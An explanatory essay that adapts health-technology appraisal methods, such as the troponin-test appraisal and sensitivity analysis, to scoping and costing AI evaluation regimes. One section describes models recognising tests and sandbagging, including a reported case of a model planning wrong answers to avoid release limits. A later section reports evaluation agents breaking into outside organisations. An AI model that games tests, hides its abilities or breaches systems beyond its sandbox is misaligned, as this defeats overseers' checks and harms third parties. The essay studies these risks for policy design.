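NICE's *High-sensitivity troponin tests for the early rule out of NSTEMI* (2020) recommended 11 products. Eight were in its cost-effectiveness model. The other three had little or no accuracy data, but the committee accepted them because they used the same methods and reagents as products with such data. TriageTrue, the ninth product in the model, had an ICER of £4,729 in the secondary analysis. NICE still asked for more research before hospitals used it routinely, because the only study had tested it on stored plasma, whereas doctors in the emergency department would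 use it on fresh whole blood.

The committee recommended several strategies rather than a single best one, because the differences in cost and QALYs were small and it did not think the studies allowed a reliable comparison between products. This also let hospitals keep their existing equipment contracts. In its *Resource impact report* (2020), NICE estimated that about 1,600 people in every 100,000 would have a high-sensitivity test each year, and that hospitals would admit around 70 fewer people.

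### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis examines how far a result depends on inputs that the analyst doesn't know exactly. (The name has nothing to do with the sensitivity of a test.) The simplest form is one-way analysis, which changes one input at a time and leaves the others alone. For the invented clinic, where the ICER was about £20,100, it gives these results:

| Input | Original value | Other values | Resulting ICERs |
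|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 10% | 5%, 20% | £47,600, £10,900 |
| Sensitivity of the new test | 90% | 85%, 95% | £27,200, £16,400 |
| QALYs gained per case treated | 0.5 | 0.4, 0.6 | £26,600, £16,200 |
| QALYs lost per false positive | 0.02 | 0.01, 0.05 | £18,100, £30,000 |
| Price of the new test | £100 | £80, £120 | £17,700, £22,600 |

Over these ranges, prevalence matters most and the price of the test matters least, so a better estimate of prevalence would help the clinic more than a discount on the test. The same method can find a switching value, the point at which the decision changes. With a limit of £30,000 per QALY, the new test is worth having if at least 7% of the patients are ill.

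In the troponin appraisal, the most influential inputs in the secondary analysis included the death rates after heart attacks and the discount rate. Standard testing remained cheaper and less effective than the new tests even when these inputs were set to the extremes of their plausible ranges.

One-way analysis can miss problems that arise when several inputs are wrong together. If the new test's sensitivity in the clinic is 85% and treatment gains only 0.4 QALY, the ICER is about £36,900, higher than either change produces alone. Scenario analysis can change several inputs at once, or replace an assumption about how the disease or the health service works. Westwood and colleagues ran three scenarios. In one, patients with false positives received treatment for a heart attack. In another, the higher risk after a missed heart attack lasted for life instead of one year. The third used the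 manufacturers' own prices.

In the base case, the lifetime risk made missing a heart attack more harmful, so Dimension Vista became the best choice from £7,874 per QALY upwards instead of from £20,190. In the secondary analysis, the ICER of every new strategy stayed below £10,000 in all three scenarios.

Neither method shows how likely the different results are, so analysts use probabilistic sensitivity analysis. They describe each uncertain input as a range of values, some more likely than others. A computer then draws one value for each input, calculates the costs and QALYs, and repeats this many times. If a test has the highest net benefit in 700 of 1,000 repetitions, analysts report a 70% probability that it is cost-effective.

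The option with the best average result can differ from the one most likely to be best. In the troponin base case, Dimension Vista had the best average result at £30,000 per QALY but only a 22% probability of being the best strategy, while an Access strategy had a 36% probability. An option can be best more often and still have a lower average if it does much worse when it isn't best. A committee that wants the most health from its budget should choose the option with the best average and use the probability to judge how likely that choice is to be wrong.

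The probability that a treatment is cost-effective appears to have influenced NICE's decisions. Adalsteinsson and Toumi (2013), in *Benefits of probabilistic sensitivity analysis*, examined 31 of them, mostly on drugs, published by January 2012, and found that committees tended to recommend treatments when this probability was at least 40%. They caution that the cost per QALY is probably closely correlated with the probability, so the figures can't show which of the two the committees followed.

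They also point out that probabilistic analysis can't reduce uncertainty about the analytical method. The troponin analysts ran probabilistic versions of both the base case and the secondary analysis, but a single assumption about patients with conflicting results reversed the ranking.

### How these models go wrong

Analysts often take a test's accuracy from one group of patients and apply it to another. They can correct for a difference in prevalence by changing one number in the tree, but sensitivity and specificity can differ too. In one study of the Elecsys test, a single sample with the usual cut-off detected 97% of heart attacks in people over 70 and 88% in younger people. Other studies found that specificity was lower in patients with worse kidney function. If the invented clinic's new test had a sensitivity of 80% among local patients instead of the published 90%, its ICER would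 be about £45,300.

A model also has to predict what doctors will do with a result. Suppose the clinic's doctors notice how many false positives the new test produces and start to ignore a fifth of its positive results. The test's accuracy would be unchanged, but they would treat 72 ill patients, two more than with the old test, and 144 well patients, 54 more. If the ignored results do neither good nor harm, the new test would cost £111,000 more than the old one and reduce health slightly, by 0.08 QALY.

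Doctors' behaviour also affects the savings. The troponin model assumed that standard testing kept patients in hospital for 14 hours, and clinical experts thought 24 hours was more likely for those who tested negative. But in High-STEACS, the median stay for patients without heart damage was 7 hours with standard testing and 4 hours after the change. This reduction is much smaller than the model assumed, although a median gives little weight to the patients who stayed longest. The assessment group thought a different length of stay was unlikely to change its conclusions.

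Another error is to assume that two tests make mistakes independently. Suppose that the clinic uses both of its tests and treats anyone who is positive on either. If the tests' mistakes were independent, the new test would miss 10% of the 30% of cases that the old one misses, so together they would miss only 3%. But both tests may fail on the same patients, such as those at an early stage of the disease. If the old test misses every case that the new one misses, the pair still misses 10%, and adding the old test finds no more cases. The troponin analysts avoided this error by using studies that had measured the accuracy of each whole sequence of samples.

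A poorly chosen comparator can make almost any test look cost-effective. The clinic's new test has an ICER of about £8,900 compared with no testing and £20,100 compared with the old test. The lower figure is correct, but it is irrelevant if the clinic already uses the old test, because patients already get most of the benefit it includes.

An inaccurate description of the comparator can also bias the analysis against a new test. The base case assumed that standard troponin testing was perfect, so a new test could not find any heart attacks that the old one missed. Yet a 2017 economic study in the group's own review had put the sensitivity of standard care at 69%, compared with 87% for a one-hour strategy.

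NICE's comparator was also partly out of date. The committee noted that most emergency departments were already set up for high-sensitivity testing and that many used it to rule out heart attacks early, although some stakeholders reported that hospitals had not routinely adopted early rule-out. Hospitals already using early rule-out needed to compare high-sensitivity strategies with each other rather than with a 12-hour wait, but the committee found the evidence too weak to tell whether one was better than another.

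## Setting the scope for an appraisal of AI evaluation

The troponin appraisal used a partly outdated comparator, and careful modelling could not make up for that. A body appraising an AI evaluation regime could make the same mistake, so it should start by writing a scope, as NICE does.

An appraisal of AI evaluation would first have to choose which regime to assess. Three arrangements now in law or practice are candidates, and they place different demands on developers.

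The European Union places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Under the legal text in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, providers must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, and report serious incidents. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) also lists adequate cybersecurity.

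The audit rule in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies that have annual revenues above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. From 2028 they must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they have complied. The governor signed the Act on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the comparable laws in California and New York do not require such audits.

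The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests some models before release by agreement with their developers. The arrangement does not require developers to submit a model or delay its release.

None of these has the simple rule of the hypothetical cyber regime, under which a high score obliges the developer to add safeguards or hold the model back. That makes the cyber regime easier to appraise, and its scope could look like this:

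| Item | Proposed scope | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Models | New models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and major updates to them | All new models; models that do well on a short screening test |
| Intervention | Outside cyber tests before release, with a binding response to a high score | Tests with no set response; an audit of the developer's own tests |
| Comparator | What developers would do without the rule | No testing; monitoring after release |
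| Outcomes | Damage and injuries from attacks, benefits lost through delay, cost of tests and safeguards | Number of dangerous models found |
| Perspective | The world, with separate results for the country and the developer | The country or the developer alone |
| Period | Five years of the regime | The working life of one model |

### Which models to include

Widening the scope catches more dangerous models, but each one costs more to find, for the same reason that the invented clinic's test did worse when fewer patients were ill. Suppose 5 of 20 large models are dangerous, but only 1 of 200 smaller ones is. On average, a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% would find 4 of the dangerous large models and raise 1.5 false alarms. Testing the smaller models too would find another 0.8 dangerous models and raise about 20 more false alarms.

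A regulator can apply a limit based on computing power before anyone runs a test, but such a limit is crude. The European limit is ten times lower than the Illinois one, and a small model that is unusually good at hacking would fall below both. A cheap screening test for every model, followed by the full test for those that do well, might identify such a model. Soares and colleagues found that a sequence of two tests could beat either test alone, so the scope should at least include this option.

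The scope also has to define what counts as a new model. Illinois counts the computing used for later training towards a model's total, but it leaves each large developer to describe how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new public report. Copying this approach would give developers a reason to describe large changes as small. Illinois also covers the risks of models that a company uses only internally. A test before release comes too late for those risks, so the scope must either add an earlier test or state that it excludes internal use.

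### The test and the response to it

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises evaluators to identify the decision a test will inform before they design the test. In its example, an official must decide whether to allow the release of an AI system that could help software developers attack the infrastructure they work on. The developers can already program and know the network, so the official would learn little from testing the system on either. They may be unable to move from one computer to another without setting off the security software, so Gekker and colleagues test the system for that ability.

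They also want everyone to agree, before the results arrive, on what score counts as dangerous. Disputes over that score are manageable at the design stage, but after a model has failed they can turn into a negotiation over whether it failed.

The scope should include the response to an evaluation's result, because a result that cannot change any decision has no value as information. Suppose that 5% of new models are dangerous and that releasing a dangerous model does £400 million of damage on average. Safeguards remove the danger completely but cost £30 million per model, including the benefits lost while the developer adds them. Without a test, releasing every model without safeguards costs an average of 0.05 × £400 million = £20 million per model, which is less than the cost of adding safeguards to every model.

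A test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% is positive for 13.5% of the models. If developers add safeguards only to those models, they spend an average of £4.05 million per model tested, and the dangerous models that the test misses cause an average of another £4 million of damage. The test saves £11.95 million per model, before the cost of testing. If developers release every model regardless of its score, the average damage stays at £20 million and the test saves nothing.

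A test can also be worthless when the danger is very large. If a dangerous model did £20 billion of damage, the best policy without a test would be to add safeguards to every model. After a negative result, the chance of danger would still be about 1.2% and the expected damage £231 million, so a sensible developer would add the £30 million safeguards after either result.

People other than the developer may act on an evaluation result. For example, a bank that learns what a new model can do might repair its systems sooner. An appraisal can count that benefit if its scope lists the bank's response and someone estimates how often such responses happen.

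The response to the Illinois audit is harder to trace. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's requirements, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. But the company chooses the thresholds in its own framework, so it could pass the audit with a framework that lets a dangerous model through. The Act's section on frameworks and audits does not require a company to withdraw a model after a bad report. An appraisal would have to estimate how often an audit, or the prospect of one, led a company to strengthen its safeguards or change a release. It would need the same estimate for the UK's voluntary tests.

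### The comparator

"No testing" is the simplest comparator, but it is usually the wrong one because it would credit the regime with catching every dangerous model that the developer would have caught anyway. It is appropriate only for developers that would otherwise do no testing.

For most large developers, the better starting point is their own testing, but outsiders can't easily judge its quality. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. It found the developers' reports sparse and often superficial on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. This is only indirect evidence for appraising a cyber regime. Developers may run tests that they don't publish, and the study excluded joint evaluations with bodies such as the UK AI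 Security Institute because those dealt with other subjects, such as biosecurity.

Monitoring after release is a third possibility. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that a test before release cannot find harms that build up over months, such as a teenager's dependence on an AI companion, or show how attackers adapt once a model is in use. However, they cite a survey in which fewer than half of organisations monitored their AI systems in operation. An appraisal that assumed thorough monitoring would therefore understate the value of testing before release. Monitoring is also a poor substitute for testing where a single attack could do great damage before anyone noticed it, or where users can download the model and the developer can't take it back. Testing and monitoring can work together, so the scope should compare each alone with the two combined.

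NICE normally leaves the technology under appraisal out of the comparator, even if some hospitals already use it. That convention would mislead in an appraisal of a legal duty to test. If a developer already gives its models to outside testers, the duty adds only what the developer would not have done voluntarily, such as submitting a model it expects to fail.

Voluntary commitments complicate an appraisal of the Illinois audit in the same way. CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal* describes a non-binding White House accord of September 2026 under which OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia agreed to use independent external audits. The state's audit requirement changes little for these companies if they keep to the accord, but may change a great deal if they don't. The appraisal should calculate both cases, because nobody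 yet knows how closely the companies will follow the accord.

### Outcomes and the people they affect

For a cyber regime, the outcomes that matter are the losses from attacks, the benefits that users forgo during a delay, and the cost of tests and safeguards. The number of dangerous models that the tests find is the easiest outcome to count but the least useful, because it reflects only how accurate the tests are.

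An appraisal should cover more harms than legal definitions of catastrophic risk do. Illinois's Act defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model materially contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. This limit keeps the law focused on the worst cases, but it would exclude two thousand separate frauds of $1 million each, which together would do $2 billion of damage. An appraisal should, however, follow the Act in leaving out risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, since keeping such information out of a model's answers prevents little harm.

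NICE mainly counts patients' health and the costs to the NHS and social services. An appraisal of AI evaluation has no established rule for whose costs and benefits to count. Suppose an evaluation regime costs £5 million per model and prevents £40 million of damage around the world, of which £4 million would fall on the country that runs it and £0.5 million on the developer. The world as a whole gains £35 million, but the country loses £1 million if it pays for the tests, and the developer loses £4.5 million if it pays instead.

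The developer's figure helps predict whether the developer will cooperate, and the country's figure matters to a finance ministry. Neither figure shows whether the regime is worth having for everyone it affects, so the proposed scope makes the world the main perspective. A government may still decide to count only its own residents. The European duties refer to risks "at Union level", and the official in Gekker and colleagues' example looks only at infrastructure within the official's own jurisdiction.

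The scope should also name groups for whom the results may differ. Williams and Scurrell argue that developers tend to test for a typical adult user, and cite a voice assistant that in 2021 told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug. For a cyber regime, the relevant groups are potential victims, such as large banks, which can respond to a warning within days, and small hospitals, which may have nobody to read it.

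### The period

The troponin model followed patients for up to 60 years, because a missed heart attack can shorten a life by decades. An AI model may be obsolete within a year or two, and an appraisal that covered only one model would assign the whole cost of setting up the regime to that model. A period of several years spreads that cost over many models and gives testers time to improve.

An appraisal over a much longer period would depend on guesses about technology and law. In the United States, the law could change within months. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a federal bill that would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in areas that include third-party auditing, although one of the bill's sponsors now wants more protective state laws to stand. Five years is a compromise, and the analysts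 should check whether three or ten would change the conclusion. How long a single test result stays valid is a separate question, because a regime that lasts for years may need to retest the same model.

### Few models and no agreed definition of danger

The medical lessons about accuracy, decisions and comparators all carry over to AI. The difficulties lie in the numbers that go into the calculation.

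Researchers can measure a medical test's sensitivity on hundreds of patients who have the disease, but there may be only a handful of dangerous AI models. If a test caught all five that had ever existed, its sensitivity might seem to be 100%, but a test with a sensitivity of 55% would also catch all five about one time in twenty. Giving each model hundreds of tasks makes that model's score more precise but doesn't increase the number of dangerous models in the sample. Evaluators can add older models, or models deliberately trained to have a dangerous skill, though these may be easier to catch than real cases. The appraisal should therefore use a wide range for sensitivity and report the switching value within it.

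Measuring sensitivity also requires a way to establish which models are actually dangerous. Doctors can check a positive capsule sponge result with an endoscopy, but no equivalent exists for an AI model, because the danger depends on who uses it and how well the targets defend themselves. Even a simple test task can measure the wrong thing. Gekker and colleagues describe one in which a model must find a flaw in a piece of code. The model may recall the flaw from its training data or, if it has internet access, look up the answer. Without internet access, though, the test no longer resembles a real attack.

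The best available solution is for experts to agree in advance on a working definition of danger. Gekker and colleagues suggest tying it to a baseline, such as whether the model adds to what attackers can already do. An experiment could then check the test against this definition by having some teams attack a mock network with the model's help and others without it. Experts will still disagree about where to draw the line. The troponin result reversed when analysts changed one assumption about the reference test, so analysts appraising an AI evaluation should repeat their calculations under at least one stricter and one looser definition.

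### Models that behave differently under test

Unlike a blood sample, an AI model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected when emissions were being tested and temporarily reduced them. The example shows that a machine need not be conscious to do this. A model could behave well in tests but badly in use, or deliberately score below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

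Kovařík and colleagues reproduce a case involving Anthropic's Claude 3.7. The test documents stated that a high biology score would prevent the model's release. In its written reasoning, the model planned to give some wrong answers, then remarked that this might be a test of ethical behaviour. It submitted the correct answers. The examples of deception they found in AI models came from simulated settings. However, their evidence ends in June 2025, and models have become much more capable since.

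They use an imaginary coding assistant to show how much depends on the problem. Its developer initially believes there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it would sometimes insert security flaws on purpose. If a misaligned assistant did this in 1% of tasks, whether or not it was being tested, its probability of completing 1,000 tests without inserting a flaw would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰. If the assistant passed every test, the odds that it is misaligned would be less than 1 in 20,000.

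Suppose that a misaligned assistant can recognise nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those. Only 100 of the 1,000 tests then provide any information, and a perfect record reduces the probability of misalignment from 50% to 27%. If the assistant recognises every test, a perfect record leaves the probability at 50%.

Sandbagging, in which a model hides a skill it has, lowers the sensitivity of tests for dangerous abilities. It has little effect on their specificity, because a model can't easily break into a network, for example, without the skill to do so. A high score is therefore still a reason to act, but a low score is less reassuring.

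Evaluators can make tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use, for instance by building them from real tasks. They may have to keep updating these tests, because Kovařík and colleagues describe a similar arms race in computer security, where antivirus companies set up decoy machines and virus writers try to make viruses that detect them. Monitoring after release gives a second check, because it observes the behaviour that matters. The appraisal itself should include a scenario in which the tests miss every model that can detect them, so that the committee can see whether the regime is worth its cost only when that scenario is left out.

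### Fast replacement, third parties and the missing unit

Developers replace models quickly, but this is the easiest difference to handle because NICE already faces it with software. The appraisal can assess the evaluation regime instead of any one model, and give a switching value for the tests' sensitivity, below which the regime would not be worth its cost. But each time testers measured that sensitivity, they would again have too few dangerous models to measure it on.

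A patient usually wants her test to be right, but a developer gains from a clean result even if it is wrong, because much of the harm from a dangerous model falls on other people. The appraisal can address part of this problem by counting those people's losses in full, but the rest depends on who does the testing. Illinois bars auditors from having a financial interest in the company and bars the company from tying payment to the findings. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again, so the appraisal shouldn't assume that a paid auditor reports every problem.

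The QALY has no counterpart in AI. Cyberattacks cause financial losses, injuries, deaths and theft of private records, and users lose time and convenience when a release is delayed. Analysts could convert all of these into money, using the values governments already place on preventing a death when they plan roads. This gives a single net benefit, but the conversion is least convincing for the largest disasters, where market prices and past decisions offer little guidance.

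Analysts could instead list each outcome in its own unit and leave the committee to weigh them, which is more transparent but makes regimes harder to compare. It is better to put a monetary value on the outcomes that analysts can reasonably value that way and report the others beside the total, as NICE already requires for effects that a model leaves out.

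## What AI evaluation itself costs

Most of what goes into an AI evaluation has a market price, so analysts can estimate what the tests cost without deciding what a prevented attack is worth. Published figures usually cover only one or two of the costs that a full estimate would include.

| Item | What it pays for | How it varies |
|---|---|---|
| Test development | Designing tasks and agreeing what score counts as dangerous | Fixed until the test goes out of date |
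| Human baselines | Skilled people attempting the same tasks | Fixed for each test |
| Secure access | Isolated computers, vetted staff, protection of the developer's secrets | Partly fixed, partly per model |
| Computing | Running the model on every task, usually several times | Per model |
| Expert time | Adapting tools to the model and reading what it did | Per model |
| Compliance staff | The developer's reports, records and dealings with auditors | Partly per company, partly per model |
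| Public evaluator | Permanent staff, facilities and management | Mostly fixed per year |

The relevant costs are those beyond the comparator's, so if a developer already runs a test to the required standard, a rule requiring that test adds paperwork but no testing cost.

### Fixed costs and the cost of one more model

Suppose a set of cyber tests costs £2 million to build and £50,000 to run on each model. If the tests stay useful for 60 models, the average cost is about £83,000 per model. If models become too capable for them after 20, the average is £150,000. The marginal cost, which is the cost of testing one more model, is £50,000 either way. A government deciding whether to build the tests should count the £2 million. Once it has built them, that money is already spent, and the decision to test another model should depend on the £50,000.

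The average therefore depends on how long a test lasts. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, expects evaluations to run for many years before they need major updates. That seems optimistic for cyber tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that the length of cyber task that leading models can complete has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the length would grow about 34-fold in two years. Once every new model passes a test, the test can no longer separate dangerous models from the rest.

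### Computing

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard compares AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. It spent about $40,000 running nine models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), for a total of 21,730 attempts, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a Hugging Face article linked to the EvalEval Coalition, a research collaboration. That averages about $1.84 per attempt, or $494 for one model on one benchmark.

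The cost of a particular test can be far from these averages. One pass through a single benchmark on the leaderboard cost from 12 cents to $2,829, depending on the tasks, the model and the software around it. Spending more did not reliably give a better measurement of ability. On one benchmark, an agent that cost $2,828 to test solved 28.5% of the tasks, while another that cost $1,686 solved 57.6%.

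A small choice in the setup can account for most of an evaluation's cost. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), researchers had an agent write a simple breathing-exercise app and submit it to Apple's App Store. Writing and submitting the app cost $25, but checking for Apple's decision over the next ten days cost about $975. The researchers think changes to the software could have cut the total by a factor of ten. The $1,000 total excludes whatever Apple spent on reviewing the app.

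These prices are for a single run, and agents perform differently from run to run. On a customer-service benchmark, performance fell from 60% on one run to 25% when the agent had to succeed consistently over eight. Repeating the whole leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. If the runs are independent, eight of them reduce the random error in a score by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The second run reduces the error by 29% and the eighth by only 6%, though both cost the same.

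Repeated trials are worth more in a test for dangerous abilities, because an attacker may need only one success. A model that succeeds in 10% of break-in attempts will probably fail a single trial, but it has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight trials.

The amount of computing allowed in each attempt matters even more. AISI's 2026 research briefing *More compute, more capability* measures computing in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% chance of completing cyber tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million, they had the same chance of completing tasks that take about 14 hours. Long tasks need the most computing, so a low limit cuts off the most worrying tasks first and makes a capable model look safe.

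At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, a test with 100 tasks and eight attempts at each would cost at most $10,000 under the lower limit and $200,000 under the higher one. Whether the extra $190,000 is worth spending depends on the subject. On a benchmark of health questions, AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model complete harder tasks.

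An expensive test can give early warning of what many people will soon be able to do cheaply, even if few attackers could now afford 50 million tokens per task. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) reports that the price of a given level of performance had been falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, though Cottier was unsure that this would continue. Even at the slowest of those rates, an attempt that costs $250 today would cost about $28 in a year. Cottier puts the cost of thorough evaluation at perhaps millions of dollars a year.

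Evaluators have found few ways to cut costs. For benchmarks of simple questions, researchers have reduced the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked models in nearly the same order. For agents, the best reduction is a factor of 2 to 3.5. Sharing results may save more, since a developer, a university, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same tests on the same model. But published answers can end up in the next model's training data, which would make the test unreliable sooner.

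All these sums are small compared with the cost of training. Hugging Face estimates that training a leading model costs roughly $50 million to $100 million, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that New York's law applies only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing. Eight repeats of the leaderboard cost about $35,600 for each of its nine models, or 0.04% to 0.07% of Hugging Face's estimate. A developer can therefore afford the tests, but whether they are worth having depends on the harm they prevent.

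### Staff, human baselines and secure access

The computing bill doesn't include the cost of the people who run the tests. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee in the US government at about $350,000 a year, or $200 an hour for someone who works 1,750 hours. Evaluators have to try different tools to bring out a model's full ability, then read long records of its work to see whether it failed because it lacked the skill or because the question was faulty. Reading one in ten of the leaderboard's 21,730 attempts, at ten minutes each, would take 362 hours and cost about $72,000, compared with $40,000 for the computing.

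Human baselines can cost even more. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared models with people on seven research engineering tasks, each with an eight-hour limit. One pass by a model costs $140 to $840 in computing. The human comparison needed 71 attempts by experts, which would cost about $114,000 if each attempt took the full eight hours and experts were paid $200 an hour. METR can reuse that baseline for every later model, so the fixed cost per model is small.

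Secure access is harder to price. Outside testers may need access to parts of a model that the developer treats as trade secrets, or to a version without its usual safeguards. The developer then has to provide protected computers and staff to supervise the work. These costs depend on the building, the contract and the sensitivity of the model, and they are rarely included in published benchmark costs.

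### Public evaluators

AISI has £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has about $15 million. The president's 2027 budget request would raise this to $27 million. IFP estimates that the centre needs $84 million a year to do everything the government has asked of it.

IFP's estimate can be roughly divided into fixed work, with $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards, and recurring work, with $13.7 million for running evaluations and monitoring the field. Computing adds only 8% to the cost of staff and overheads, which may be too low if AISI is right about large test budgets.

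An appraisal should count only the part of CAISI's budget that a testing rule would add, because CAISI also recruits experts, advises other agencies and represents the United States in standards organisations. IFP notes that $84 million is about the price of one F-35 fighter jet. The comparison helps readers picture the sum, but the opportunity cost is whatever else the government would have bought with the money, which is probably not a jet.

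The European Union relies partly on contractors to assess AI risks. Its AI Office employs over 140 people, more than 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender for help with assessing risks. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, one of the tender's six lots will provide threat models, benchmarks and assessments of leading models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. That lot therefore combines the fixed cost of building tests with the recurring cost of using them.

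In Illinois and New York, large developers pay fees that help fund the regulator (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). An analyst who added these fees to the regulator's budget would count the same money twice. If a regulator spends $5 million and recovers all of it from developers, the cost to society is still $5 million.

### What compliance costs developers

The most detailed estimate for Europe comes from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The group, which favours strict rules for large models, costed a draft proposed by the European Parliament, so its figures do not describe the final Act. The table gives its estimates for one model at three levels of training computation.

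| Computing operations | Internal evaluation | External evaluation | Documents and quality management | Total | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €362,500 | €101,162 | €360,000 | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €483,333 | €137,948 | €360,000 | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ | €644,042 | €410,201 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The total rises by only 72% while the training computation rises a hundredfold, largely because internal evaluation is assumed to take a third longer with each tenfold increase in computation. The estimate for internal evaluation covers five people's salaries for a few months but no computing, so it would exclude the large test budgets that AISI now recommends. The figures for documents and quality management draw on the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which estimated that technical documents cost €20,000 to €30,000 for a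 high-risk AI system and that a quality management system costs about €330,000.

Official estimates in the United States are narrower. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) examined a draft of the state's AI safety law that still included independent audits. It expected the state's Department of Justice to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mainly on eight staff. It did not estimate what developers would pay for the audits. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) expected a proposed AI commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, but the commission would do much more than the department, including certifying companies' safety plans and, in limited circumstances, delaying new capabilities.

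In 2024, the US Department of Commerce estimated that a proposed reporting rule would take AI developers 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divides this into 333 hours per company. At about $101 an hour, the wage he quotes for lawyers in California, the work would cost each company around $33,500. Industry groups said the official figure was much too low, and the head of a payments company suggested $570,000 or more. These critics had an interest in a high estimate, and none of the figures came from a company that had complied with the rule.

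Rinehart also asked three AI chatbots to estimate the hours and got answers from 280 to 1,140. The spread gives a sense of the uncertainty, but the chatbots lacked records of real compliance work. His better evidence is the US Government Accountability Office's 2018 review of 200 official paperwork estimates. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. An appraisal should therefore use a wide range for compliance costs and replace it with companies' actual spending once a rule is in force.

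None of these estimates includes the value of time lost before release, which can be far larger than the bill for testing. A percentage of a leading developer's investment also doesn't measure the burden on a small firm.

### Harm done by testing

A biopsy can cause bleeding or infection, and appraisers subtract that harm from the test's benefit. AI evaluations can also cause harm. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

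At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. The incidents dated back to April. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

The costs of such incidents include investigations and repairs by the victims, and the work that developers suspend while they fix their systems. OpenAI afterwards paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios, and Anthropic said in August that it had halted external cyber evaluations. The halt also meant losing the information those evaluations would have provided.

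Even a small risk of an incident can substantially raise the expected cost of an evaluation. If one evaluation in 500 caused £20 million of damage, the expected harm would be £40,000 per evaluation, which is more than many tests cost to run. Developers would run some of the same tests without a new rule, so part of this harm would also occur in the comparator. A rule could reduce the harm by requiring better isolation. But isolation costs money, and it can make a test less realistic, because a real attacker would have access to the internet.

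### Suitable, necessary and balanced

A regulator who knows what each evaluation costs still has to choose among them. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply the European legal principle that a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Several of them, including the two lead authors, work at the EU's AI Office but write in a personal capacity.

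An evaluation is suitable if it provides at least a minimum amount of information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues ask whether it is realistic, sensitive, specific and rigorous. They call an evaluation "sensitive" if it detects meaningful changes in a model's performance and "specific" if it concerns the risk in question, which differs from how doctors use these two words.

An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation is at least as informative and less burdensome. Burden includes the money and time spent developing and running the evaluation, as well as its intrusiveness, such as a need to see sensitive parts of the model or interrupt its use. On a plot of information against burden, the necessary evaluations form a frontier.

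In the last step, balancing, the regulator chooses a point on that frontier. A more dangerous model justifies a more burdensome test, and a burden counts for more if the company is small and less if the company caused the difficulty itself. The regulator should reject a test only if its burden clearly outweighs its benefit.

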